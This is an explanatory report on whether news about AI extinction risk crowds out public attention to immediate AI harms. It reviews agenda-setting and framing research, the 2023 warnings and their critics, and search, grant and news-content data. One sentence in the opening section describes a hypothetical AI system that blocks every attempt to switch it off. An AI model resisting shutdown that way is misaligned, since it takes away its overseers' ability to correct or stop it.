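# Does news about AI extinction risk draw public attention away from other AI harms?

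## How news coverage can change what people worry about

The distraction hypothesis is the claim that attention to existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) reduces attention to the harms that AI causes now or will soon cause. Critics made this claim in 2023, when leading AI scientists and company heads warned that AI might wipe out humanity, and again around a second wave of warnings in September 2026. That month, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) wrote in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that a constant focus on the end of the world had made matters worse. The science writer Philip Ball (2026) made the claim in the title of *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. Their opponents reply that worry about one AI risk does not reduce worry about the others, and may even increase it.

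An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of human control over the future. In the standard example, engineers build an AI system far more capable than any person and give it a badly specified goal. Being switched off would prevent the system from reaching that goal, so it uses its skill at planning and persuasion to successfully block every attempt to switch it off. Immediate harms are the ones AI causes now or is about to cause, such as bias, misinformation, fraud, job loss and harm to children. One example is a teenager using an image generator to make fake nude pictures of a classmate.

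Writers on both sides use these terms loosely. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" used interchangeably in the literature. They chose extinction as the core meaning because most of the argument is about it. The line between existential risk and immediate harm is also unclear. Swoboda and colleagues treat an AI-assisted biological weapon as a route to extinction, but such a weapon doesn't require an AI that can outwit its makers, and a reporter might reasonably classify it as present-day misuse. Anyone who counts news stories has to decide how to classify such cases, and that decision changes the totals.

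### Agenda setting and framing

Agenda setting happens when the amount of news coverage an issue gets affects how important people think it is. The political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote in 1963 that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". For the founding study, *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, McCombs and Shaw interviewed 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not yet firmly chosen a candidate in the 1968 US presidential campaign. The researchers asked each voter which two or three things the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. Over roughly the same weeks, they sorted the political coverage in the nine newspapers, magazines and newscasts that served the town, and compared how much weight the news and the voters gave to the main campaign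 issues. The correlation was 0.967 for prominent stories and 0.979 for minor ones, where 1 would be a perfect match.

McCombs and Shaw acknowledged that correlations do not prove agenda setting, since editors might be following their readers' interests, or both might be reacting to the same events. They thought the first explanation unlikely, partly because five of the nine outlets were national and none of the other four came from Chapel Hill. They argued against the second on the grounds that most voters see a campaign only through the news. That argument applies only partly to AI. People who have lost work to a chatbot or received a scam call from a cloned voice know about the harm without the news, whereas nobody has first-hand experience of extinction. If the news has most influence where people have little else to go on, extinction coverage should affect worry about extinction more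 than worry about fraud. The study also compared voters as a group with the news as a whole, so it cannot show how coverage affected any individual reader.

Agenda setting changes salience, which is how readily an issue comes to mind and how high people rank it among other issues. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, applies the word to single pieces of information, which become salient when an audience finds them noticeable, meaningful or memorable. He adds that salience depends on the reader as well as the text. Readers can remember a passing mention that fits what they already believe and overlook a heavily emphasised idea that does not.

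News reports can change how people judge an issue by stressing one aspect of it, an effect called framing. Entman defines framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient, so as to promote a particular view of what the problem is, what causes it, who is to blame or what to do. He illustrates it with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the first programme was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72% preferred it to a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everybody. When the same programme was described as 400 certain deaths, 22% preferred it. Entman adds that a frame that calls attention to some aspects of a subject directs attention away from the rest, so framing bears directly on the question of distraction.

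Suppose a company announces a model that finds flaws in software faster than any human team. One reporter describes it as a step towards machines that nobody can control, quotes a researcher on extinction and ends with calls for a pause. Another describes it as a help to fraudsters, quotes a bank and ends by discussing consumer law. The first report is part of the existential-risk narrative, meaning coverage or argument that presents AI chiefly as a possible cause of catastrophe. A researcher who measured only the volume of AI coverage would count each report as one AI story and miss the difference between them.

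In *Framing, Agenda Setting, and Priming*, Scheufele and Tewksbury (2007) distinguish agenda setting, which affects whether people think about an issue, from framing, which affects how they think about it. They suggest that exposure alone may be enough for agenda setting, while framing probably requires attention. Someone who scrolls past many headlines about AI extinction could therefore rank AI higher among the country's problems without accepting that extinction is the main danger it poses.

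### Crowding out and spillover

Crowding out is one subject gaining attention at another's expense. The classic case for it is that of Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, who argued that a society has far more issues than it has room to deal with, so that any new one costs the others something. An American network newscast of the time ran for about 22 minutes without advertisements and held 12 to 15 stories. The audience has 24 hours in a day and limited powers of attention, and even in surveys that let people name as many important issues as they like, the average answer stops at four or five. (Psychologists have a related idea about emotion, the finite pool of worry, in which a new worry displaces an old one.)

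Zhu turned the argument into an equation. For two competing issues it amounts to this:

ΔP = b(M × Q) − c(N × P)

ΔP is the change in the share of the public that names the first issue as the country's most important problem. In the first term, M is the amount of recent news about that issue and Q is the share of people concerned about the rival issue. This term represents people who switch from the rival to the first issue because of the news. In the second term, N is the amount of news about the rival and P is the share of people already concerned about the first issue. This term represents people who switch to the rival. The researcher estimates the constants b and c from data, and they measure how strongly news about each issue draws people from the other. With more than two issues, the equation adds up terms like these for every rival.

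Zhu tested this idea on the federal budget deficit, the Persian Gulf conflict and the economic recession, using 16 national polls and 48 weeks of front pages and evening newscasts from June 1990 to April 1991. As he had predicted, news about the deficit drew concern away from the war around the government shutdown of October 1990, and news about the war drew concern away from the deficit after Iraq invaded Kuwait and again as fighting approached. Contrary to his prediction, news about the deficit and news about the war both raised concern about the recession. Zhu attributed this to reporters on those stories often speculating about damage to the economy.

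Zhu still called competition the predominant norm, because four of the six relationships ran in the predicted direction. That count is generous, since two of the four were too weak to distinguish from chance, leaving two clear cases of competition and two of the reverse. In *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence*, Peng and Zhu (2022) tested the idea over a much longer period, using Gallup polls from 1958 to 2020. They found that the public's issues mostly competed with each other and that the balance did not change over time. Issues of material security were more likely to compete, while issues that touch on values such as self-expression and quality of life were more likely to rise together.

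Both studies relied on polls in which people name the most important problem, so they have to choose between issues even when both alarm them. Experts' answers show a similar pattern. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked 20th of 24 risks by severity but eighth when the experts picked their three greatest concerns. The form of the question may not fully explain the difference, because only experts in a given risk rated its severity. A warning about extinction could lead someone to drop deepfakes from their top three concerns without worrying any less about them.

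The rival prediction is spillover, in which attention to one subject raises attention to a related one. In *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023), Vemir Ambartsoumean and Roman Yampolskiy claim, without data, that people who learn of one AI danger will almost certainly pay attention to others like it. Swoboda and colleagues see a reason to expect spillover in the scale of extinction, which they argue is so large an outcome that anyone who thinks about it has to consider many ways it could happen. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause in AI development. They concede that some trade-offs remain. For example, a person worried about bias may want developers to clean their training data, which on some views of existential risk would do nothing to reduce that risk.

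Zhu attributes the rise in concern about the recession to reporters mentioning the economy in stories about other subjects. If he is right, extinction coverage might raise worry about job loss if it mentions job loss, and might have no effect on that worry if it doesn't. He also cites a study in which coverage of AIDS, cancer and sexually transmitted diseases either changed independently or rose together. Those subjects are closely related, as AI risks are, unlike the deficit and the Gulf War.

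News coverage of one issue may also lead people to overlook a closely related one. *Ascendant Public Opinion* (Egan, Konisky and Mullin, 2022) describes how US environmental news focused increasingly on climate change over three decades, while climate change also came to dominate how the public thought about the environment. If the same happened with AI, most people would come to take "AI risk" to mean extinction. Overall concern about AI could then rise in polls while concern about biased software fell, and a pollster who asked only about AI in general would miss the decline.

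### Worry, news space and institutional action

People who argue about whether AI extinction risk is a distraction often mean different things by "distraction". Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the critics' case as four supposed effects of talk about existential risk: it feeds hype and investment, it lets technology executives dominate policy debate while they ask to regulate themselves, it lets companies steer public discussion towards the future, and it leads politicians to write bills about AI that does not exist yet. None of these claims is about what ordinary readers worry about, so a survey of readers could not refute them.

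Zhu distinguished the audience's agenda from the news agenda and the policy agenda. The distraction hypothesis should be divided in the same way, into claims about individuals' worry, news space and institutional action, any of which can be true while the others are false. For example, readers might stay just as afraid of fraud while a parliament spends its year on superhuman machines. A regulator working from complaints might open more cases about biased hiring software than before, even if newspapers stop covering the subject. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*. They call the question contested and note that evidence against distraction in individuals does not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

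The claim about individuals is that people who encounter the existential-risk narrative become less worried about immediate harms. Researchers can test this with a survey experiment, in which they give respondents different texts at random and compare their answers. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed some participants five headlines about AI as a catastrophe, others five about its immediate harms and others five about its benefits, while a control group saw none. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average in everything else, so a difference in their answers too large to be chance must come from the headlines. The result is crowding out if the catastrophe group worries less about immediate harms than the control group, and spillover if it worries more. However, participants read texts the researchers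 chose and answer in the same sitting, whereas issues in the news compete for weeks. Surveys that return to the same people over several months are closer to ordinary life, but researchers don't control who reads what.

One claim is that extinction stories take up news space that would otherwise go to stories about immediate harms. The obvious test is to count both kinds of story before and after a burst of extinction warnings. The invented figures below show how such a count can support both sides.

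| AI stories in one month (invented) | Earlier month | Later month |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate harms | 40 (40%) | 90 (30%) |
| Extinction | 10 (10%) | 100 (33%) |
| Everything else about AI | 50 (50%) | 110 (37%) |
| Total | 100 | 300 |

Immediate harms fell from 40% of AI coverage to 30%, but the number of stories about them more than doubled because total coverage tripled. Which figure matters depends on whether people read more as coverage grows. Someone who picks ten AI stories at random each month would see, on average, four about immediate harms in the earlier month and three in the later one. Someone whose reading tripled along with the coverage would go from four to nine. Zhu doubted that audiences' attention expands this way. Cable channels and newsletters had already multiplied the volume of news by 1992, but he saw little evidence that the news covered more issues, and he thought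 the number of issues audiences consider important was even less likely to grow.

The count also doesn't show whether the extinction warnings affected coverage of immediate harms. In a month full of deepfake scandals, outlets might have run 90 stories about those harms even without the warnings, or they might have run 140. Comparing outlets that covered the warnings heavily with outlets that barely covered them would help. So would studying front pages and evening newscasts, where an editor who adds one story usually has to drop another.

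The claim about institutions is that governments, funders and companies act on existential risk at the expense of immediate harms. Zhu thought budgets were the best measure of a policy agenda, and for AI the evidence would also include new laws, regulators' cases and foundation grants. In all of these records, the share devoted to immediate harms can fall even if the amount does not. For example, a government may fund an institute for extreme AI risks with new money or with money taken from an agency that polices discrimination. The share of spending that goes to immediate harms falls either way, but one concern has crowded out the other only in the second case, so a researcher has to find out where the money came from.

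## The extinction warnings of spring 2023 and the charge of distraction

Public talk of AI extinction grew quickly after 14 March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model. The first big warning was the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), whose signatories asked every laboratory to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter is dated 22 March but became news a week later. Kahn (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people had signed by then, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. By 5 May, 27,565 people had signed.

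The signatories worried about more than extinction. They asked whether machines should flood the public with propaganda, whether they should take over every job, and whether people should risk losing control of civilisation. They wanted watermarks to help people recognise synthetic material, and legal liability for harm caused by AI. Their first footnote cites a paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, and both women became leading critics of extinction talk. Gary Marcus also signed, though by 2026 he was complaining about the constant focus on the end of the world.

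On the day the letter became news, Time published *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) explained why he had not signed. He thought a six-month pause was better than none, but he believed the signatories had understated the danger and asked for too little, and he wanted developers to shut everything down.

At the start of May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, left Google so that he could speak freely about the technology's dangers. According to Fortune (2023), one of his main concerns was misuse, and he found it hard to see how anyone could stop "bad actors from using it for bad things". Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’* instead described him as warning that AI might soon outsmart people and learn to destroy humanity on its own. The two outlets framed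 the same resignation differently, and only Fast Company's framing belongs to the existential-risk narrative.

The Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published the shortest and most famous warning on 30 May. It is 22 words long and begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", placing that risk alongside others such as pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories, including Hinton, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, told the New York Times that a long list of remedies would have diluted the message, a remark that the Columbia Journalism Review also reported. Unlike the pause letter, the short statement did not mention jobs or propaganda, though a preamble acknowledged that AI poses other serious risks. If Zhu was right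 that news can raise concern about other subjects it mentions, a report on the pause letter was more likely to raise worry about job loss than a report that simply repeated the statement.

### What the critics said

Some critics made the charge before the extinction statement existed. Techdirt quoted the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan as saying that the hype in the pause letter "makes it harder to tackle real, occurring AI harms". On 15 May, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), both professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, urged people to notice when someone presents science fiction as science, and to attend to today's problems.

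Within days of the statement, Wong (2023), in *Human Extinction Makes for Brilliant PR*, interviewed several critics for The Atlantic. Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, told him that a "fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" was diverting attention from the problem that regulation needs to solve. Deborah Raji, who studies algorithmic bias, said the "sci-fi narrative" distracted people from "tractable areas that we could start working on today". Wong added that extinction might get more attention because a collapse of civilisation would also hurt the privileged, whereas the harms of existing software fall mostly on marginalised people and are therefore easy to ignore.

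Alex Hanna and Emily Bender's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, published in Scientific American that August, gave the longest list of neglected harms, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that cheats workers of their wages. They accused corporate laboratories of publishing research that misdirects "regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". In October, Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased software, said that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

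The editors of the science journal Nature had joined the criticism in June, urging people in a headline to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. They argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race each other, which helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulating them. They also objected that a homogeneous group of executives and technologists was dominating the conversation while other communities were left out.

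These are mostly claims about institutions. Whittaker, Buolamwini, Hanna and Bender were concerned with what regulators and legislators do, and the Nature editors with who gets to advise them. A group of ethicists made a claim about the news in a paper featured in the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, blaming both the doomsayers and the reporters who invite them. Hardly anyone in 2023 argued that reading about extinction would make people less afraid of fraud, although that is the claim researchers can test most cleanly.

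### The argument from finite attention

Most critics asserted the diversion without explaining how it would happen. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tried to explain it in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They argue that governments can pass only so many laws in a year, academics can study only so many dangers, and funders have to choose. Public attention is also limited, and it tends to gather on one subject because people take cues from one another about what deserves it. Calling extinction a global priority means asking everyone to rank it near the top of their list. They say this "necessarily implies" that less attention and fewer resources will go to privacy, cybersecurity, biased decisions and the effects of AI on workers. They expect climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration to lose out as well.

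Supporters of the extinction statement could answer that they want action on immediate harms too. Richards and colleagues reply that efforts to prevent extinction could hinder work on those harms. Limits on the open release of AI models might help prevent a runaway system, but they could also hamper efforts to make AI transparent or to break up monopolies. Researchers who have to fill in questionnaires about existential risk may have less time to check whether their models amplify social biases. Richards and colleagues argue that work on present harms does not hinder efforts to prevent extinction and may even help them. For example, people who have learned to resist AI-assisted scams would be better prepared for manipulation by a superintelligent machine.

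The word "necessarily" is too strong, though it is hard to dispute that attention is limited. If a minister spends an extra hour a week on extinction, that hour might come from work on biased hiring software or from work on road-building. Richards and colleagues concede that talk of rogue machines may draw policymakers and the public to AI safety, which would be spillover. Their example of open release concerns a different problem, because rules that restrict release and rules that promote transparency might conflict even if legislators had unlimited time for both.

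Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Narayanan asked, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), whether the signatories really believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. If so, they argued, the company heads who signed should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to governments. Bender put it to Wong more bluntly: "why are you still building it?" The question is awkward for Altman and Hassabis, but it has no force against Yudkowsky, who had called for such a shutdown in March.

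### Whether extinction talk serves AI companies

Many critics also thought they could see who benefited. Albert Fox Cahn, who runs a New York group that campaigns against mass surveillance, told Wong that the statement looked like "really sophisticated PR". Bender said that extinction talk makes the product seem more powerful, and so more attractive to investors. An article for Tech Policy Press pointed to the timing. Altman signed the statement shortly after suggesting that new European rules might force OpenAI to leave the continent, and those rules dealt with present-day matters such as copyright, privacy and police use of AI. (After a backlash, he said the company had no plans to leave.)

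The critics disagreed about what the companies wanted. The Nature editors thought doomsday talk weakens the case for regulation. An article in The Conversation, by contrast, suggested that established firms stand to gain from calls for regulation, because competitors can rebuild products like ChatGPT from published research. Whittaker told Wong that a new AI agency would be "regulatory sabotage", since the companies would shape it and hollow it out. She told Context that privacy laws and organised labour offered more hope. These accounts are compatible if companies welcome rules on machines that do not exist yet and resist rules on the products they sell. Altman's behaviour that spring fits this description, although an OpenAI spokesperson told Wong that the company had to work on both current and longer-term risks.

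Commercial interest does not explain well why many of the other signatories signed. Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal and one of the most respected researchers in the field, told Wong he believed AI might cause a world-ending catastrophe. In the same article, Hendrycks accused the companies of putting their race with each other ahead of safety. Altman himself had written about the danger before OpenAI existed.

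People with a stake in AI companies also argued against focusing on extinction. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the argument from finite attention, is a vice president at Google. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, warned in November 2023 against letting speculative predictions crowd out "proximate challenges". Aidan Gomez, who heads the AI company Cohere, called the extinction debate an absurd use of the public's time. If a commercial interest is a reason to discount a warning, it is also a reason to discount these dismissals. Nor does a motive to distract the public show that the public was distracted. A company might try and fail, and Richards and colleagues think that sincere people are causing the distraction without meaning to.

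Critics have continued to make this argument. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, accuses technology leaders of presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. A writer for Religion News Service observes that fear of extinction seems to persuade enthusiasts to spend more on AI, so that the machine they expect will turn out well. In May 2026 Bender told the BBC that the companies were saying "look over here" to hide environmental damage and exploited labour, according to the Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

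### Testing the premises

Swoboda and colleagues formalize the critics' argument. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has the four effects the critics allege, and its second is that anything with these effects distracts from today's harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether extinction talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. The table summarizes their answers.

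| Alleged effect | Does it exist? | Does extinction talk cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion | They find no evidence and credit ChatGPT | Not necessarily, since money can also go to current problems |
| Executives dominate policy debate and seek self-regulation | Partly. Academics and campaigners are prominent too | More likely their existing wealth and power do | It could, but firms in other industries do the same |
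| Companies steer debate towards the future | Little evidence | Companies seem to prefer other methods, such as restricting what staff may disclose | Somewhat, if they play down current harms |
| Politicians legislate for future AI | Recent laws suggest not | California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk | In principle |

Their answer on investment is convincing. ChatGPT impressed investors and frightened researchers in the same few months, so investment and fear would have risen together even if neither had affected the other. The Nature editors offered nothing to rule this out.

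The answer on executives is weaker. Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy executives played down the risks of their products. That makes it stranger that AI executives play up the risks of theirs, and the critics at least offer an explanation, which is that the warnings work as advertising.

On politicians, Swoboda and colleagues cite California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems and vetoed the one on catastrophic risk. But legislators had already spent time on that bill and passed it, and Buolamwini had said that legislative attention was at stake. The same legislators also passed the deepfake bills, so nothing suggests that one subject kept the other off the agenda. They also cite President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which covered bias, fraud and job loss, and acknowledge that Britain's AI Safety Summit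 that November leaned towards existential risk.

Much of this evidence comes from 2024, about a year after the wave of warnings, and much of the rest is findings that the critics had not proved their case. Swoboda and colleagues judge the critics' claims "largely unsupported" but allow that some distraction is possible. They address the limits of attention very briefly, saying that attention is not always zero-sum and that existential risk may even raise interest in other dangers. They base that last claim on one informal analysis of data from 2023.

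### A reply to the Nature editorial

The philosopher Huw Price answered the Nature editors without using any data. He and the historian Matthew Connelly published a first version of the answer that July, *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023). *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) is the fuller version. Price is not neutral, since he co-founded a centre for the study of existential risk at Cambridge and signed the pause letter.

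His title is meant as a slogan for the risk-management rule that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather might make the rubber seals in its boosters fail, and managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the real rate nearer one in 100. For a technology that might kill everybody, Price proposes the accident rate of commercial airlines, about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

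People who dismiss extinction risk therefore carry a heavier burden of proof than people who take it seriously. Mistakenly taking it seriously wastes some effort, but mistakenly dismissing it may help to cause a catastrophe. Anyone who dismisses it needs to be extremely sure, and Price says the Nature editors could not have had the expertise for that. He calls their dismissal "little short of reckless".

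Richards and colleagues had already described reasoning of this kind as a version of Pascal's wager, in which an infinite penalty outweighs everything else, however small its probability. They point out that people know an asteroid could wipe them out and still spend little on preventing it. Price replies that nobody in the AI debate is relying on tiny probabilities, because the worried experts give figures that are far from tiny. With eight billion people alive, a one-in-ten-million chance of extinction amounts to 800 expected deaths, while a one-in-a-hundred chance amounts to 80 million. Richards and colleagues could accept Price's rule and still refuse to make extinction a global priority, because they think it extremely unlikely.

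Price says less about distraction itself. He asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk, and Brauner and Chan (2023) made the same plea in Time, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*. He also says that regulators will have to deal with both, and that decisions made now may limit later choices. These are reasons to divide attention between them, but not evidence that newspapers and parliaments do so. His rule would still hold if every hour spent on extinction were taken from work on bias.

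### Searches, followers and grants

Swoboda and colleagues relied on data from a late 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who worry about existential risk. The analyst who wrote the post worked in AI governance and admitted to being closer to that camp than to its critics. The analyst complained that both sides had spent months asserting their views about distraction without checking them.

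The post's main evidence consists of Google searches from January 2022 onwards for 14 topics: four subjects, such as copyright and algorithmic bias, and ten researchers and organisations that work mainly on immediate harms. A plain comparison of before and after would mislead, because the AI boom raised interest in almost everything connected with AI. The analyst therefore used a causal model, which in a simple linear form looks like this:

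Y = βX + γA + u

X = δA + v

Y stands for searches for one of the topics, X for searches about existential risk and A for searches about AI in general. The terms u and v cover everything else that affects Y and X. The model in effect compares periods with equal interest in AI in general but different levels of interest in existential risk. It attributes any remaining difference in searches for, say, algorithmic bias to existential risk, and β measures that difference. A negative β would suggest crowding out, and a positive β would suggest spillover.

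This works only if u and v are independent, meaning that nothing except general interest in AI moves both kinds of search, which is unlikely. Someone who read Wong's article in June 2023 would have read about both the extinction statement and Emily Bender, and might have looked up both. If a big copyright lawsuit made headlines in a month when extinction had dropped out of the news, the model would make it look as if extinction talk reduced interest in copyright, even though the lawsuit's timing had nothing to do with extinction talk. Searches are also an imperfect measure of general interest in AI, and whatever they miss could push X and Y up together and look like spillover. The analyst acknowledged that the model left out likely common causes and called the results weak evidence.

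The table gives six of the 14 results. The analyst measured searches for each topic in standard deviations, a unit based on how much searches for that topic normally vary. The estimated effect is the change in searches for a topic that goes with a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk. The last column compares the months after the spring warnings with the months between ChatGPT's launch and those warnings.

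| Search topic | Estimated effect | 95% interval | Change after the warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to 0.39 | +0.5 |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | +0.1 | −0.16 to 0.30 | −0.5 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | 0.06 to 0.49 | +0.3 |
| Emily Bender | +0.4 | 0.20 to 0.59 | −0.1 |

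These effects are modest. A rise of 0.3 standard deviations would move a topic from the middle of its usual range to about the 62nd percentile. Ten of the 14 intervals include zero, among them the one for algorithmic bias, so the data don't show whether existential risk helped or hurt those topics. In the other four, searches about existential risk were associated with more interest in Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, and with less interest in copyright and AI ethics. The analyst named copyright as the only possible exception to the finding that current harms had not lost attention, but the interval for AI ethics also excludes zero.

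The only clear increases in searches were for two critics, while the only clear decreases were for two subjects. If the pattern is real, it is consistent with a public dispute in which reporters covering extinction risk asked Bender for comment. Readers who then searched for her name may have been interested in the dispute rather than wage theft. Searches for copyright are also a poor measure of declining interest in AI harms, since most people who search for it probably don't have AI in mind.

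The last column shows that searches for copyright and AI ethics rose by more than those for any other topic in the table. This is consistent with the estimates, because interest in copyright grew by less than the model would predict from the growth of interest in AI. These figures show no distraction if we measure the amount of attention, though they may show a little if we measure the share.

The analyst also tried the model on people whom extinction talk should make better known. It estimated small gains for the computer scientist Stuart Russell (0.3) and for Yudkowsky (0.1), and a small loss for the safety researcher Paul Christiano (−0.1). The analyst took this as mild support for the model. But the estimated gain for Bender was four times the gain for Yudkowsky, who had just argued in Time for shutting AI down, so the estimates probably reflect something besides the effect of one search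 on another.

On Twitter, critics who concentrated on immediate harms seem to have gained followers faster during and after the spring warnings than before, and Whittaker, Narayanan and Bender each had a sudden jump. This counts against the idea that the warnings silenced them. The faster growth may have come from the argument over extinction, which gave them an opponent and many interviews.

Of these measures, the grants are closest to what Buolamwini was worried about. The Ford Foundation gave her Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, nearly four times as much per year. It gave the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Hanna directs research, $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. The MacArthur Foundation's grants to AI for the People, a smaller group, rose from $200,000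 to $350,000, each over two years. On 1 November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on current harms, but did not say over how long.

Foundations can take months to decide on a grant, so some of this money may reflect choices made before the warnings. Ford and MacArthur were already major supporters of this kind of work, which makes them the funders least likely to drop it. The analyst did not compare these sums with funding for existential risk, so they don't show what share each received.

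These records show no sudden collapse of interest in immediate harms, or of funding for the people working on them, and a collapse caused by the warnings would probably have shown up. A smaller loss could easily have gone unnoticed, because nobody knows how fast searches, followers and grants would have grown if Hinton had stayed at Google and the Center for AI Safety had not published its statement.

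## Which AI harms the news has reported

Extinction stories can take much news space from other AI harms only if there are a fair number of them. Researchers can check this with content analysis, in which they sort a large number of news reports into categories by fixed rules and count each category. In existing counts, existential risk is a small part of the news about AI harms, though its share depends a good deal on how the researchers defined their categories.

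### A count across 27 countries

The broadest count comes from Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They used GDELT, a database that tracks online news, to find English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024 containing terms such as "chatbot" or "facial recognition". After removing unsuitable outlets and articles they couldn't download, they had 42,853 articles from 27 countries, 43% of them American. They then used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to summarize in one sentence each negative effect of AI it found, which produced 47,731 summaries from 16,312 articles.

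Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of the summaries by hand. They started with a list of risks that other researchers had compiled from government and company policies. The list did not include existential risk, so they added a category for human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. GPT-4o labelled the remaining summaries. Each summary got one label, but an article with several summaries could count towards several categories.

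| Type of harm | Share of the 16,312 articles | Share of all summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Societal (job loss, deception, election interference) | 50.6% | 31.1% |
| Legal and rights-related (privacy, bias, copyright) | 32.9% | 19.2% |
| Cognitive (mental health, overreliance) | 14.2% | 7.0% |
| Content safety (hate speech, sexual images) | 8.3% | 4.9% |
| Existential | 7.2% | 3.5% |
| Environmental | 1.9% | 1.2% |

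Existential risk ranks fifth of these six categories. The researchers gave no article shares for six other categories, such as system failures, because GPT-4o missed too many of the summaries that belonged in them. Among all 12 categories, existential risk ranks ninth by number of summaries.

Both rankings compare categories of different breadth, since the societal category combines six kinds of harm and existential risk is only one. In the hand-sorted sample, before the researchers grouped the harms, existential risk ranked eighth of 30 kinds, with 38 summaries to discrimination's 37. A critic who thinks biased software deserves far more coverage than extinction could fairly cite those numbers. GPT-4o's labels for the whole collection support that critic's case less, since 13.0% of the articles reported discrimination and about 25% reported economic harm.

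GPT-4o also misclassified some summaries. In the hand-sorted sample, it identified 95% of the existential summaries, but a quarter of those it labeled existential belonged in other categories, according to the researchers. If it made errors at the same rate throughout, the true share of existential summaries is closer to 2.7% than 3.5%. The instructions may have contributed partly to the errors. In the published version, the definition next to "existential threats" is about fairness and unequal access to AI, and closely resembles the description of ethical risks. GPT-4o seems to have relied mostly on the category's name.

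These figures limit how much other coverage extinction stories can have displaced. A share of 7.2% is about 1,180 articles, or less than 3% of all the AI articles in the collection, while about 8,250 articles reported societal harms. Even if every extinction article had replaced one about job loss or deception, the reduction would have been modest. Many of the 1,180 probably covered other harms too, since they averaged 1.4 existential summaries each, while the average article had 2.9 summaries of all kinds. Articles that mix harms could produce spillover, as in Zhu's study.

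The main weakness of the 7.2% figure is that it is an average over 34 months. Extinction warnings came in bursts, and the share may have been several times higher in June 2023. Allaham and colleagues did not break their figures down by month, so their study cannot show whether coverage of fraud or bias fell when the extinction statement came out.

Existential risk appeared in 9.0% of the articles from Europe and 6.7% of those from North America. Right-wing outlets reported existential risk more often than left-wing ones (9.1% against 6.8%) and environmental harm less often (0.7% against 2.4%). The highest figure for existential risk was 23.1%, in right-wing outlets in Australia and New Zealand, but the sample had so few of their articles that this could be three out of 13.

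### Unspecified danger

In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) studied the wording of 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites based in the United States, Britain and India. The articles date from the six months before and the six months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The researchers used software to identify the "semantic frames" in the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI. A semantic frame is a type of situation with its usual participants, a narrower idea than framing in Entman's sense. The verb "warn", for example, signals a Warning frame, in which a speaker warns about a topic.

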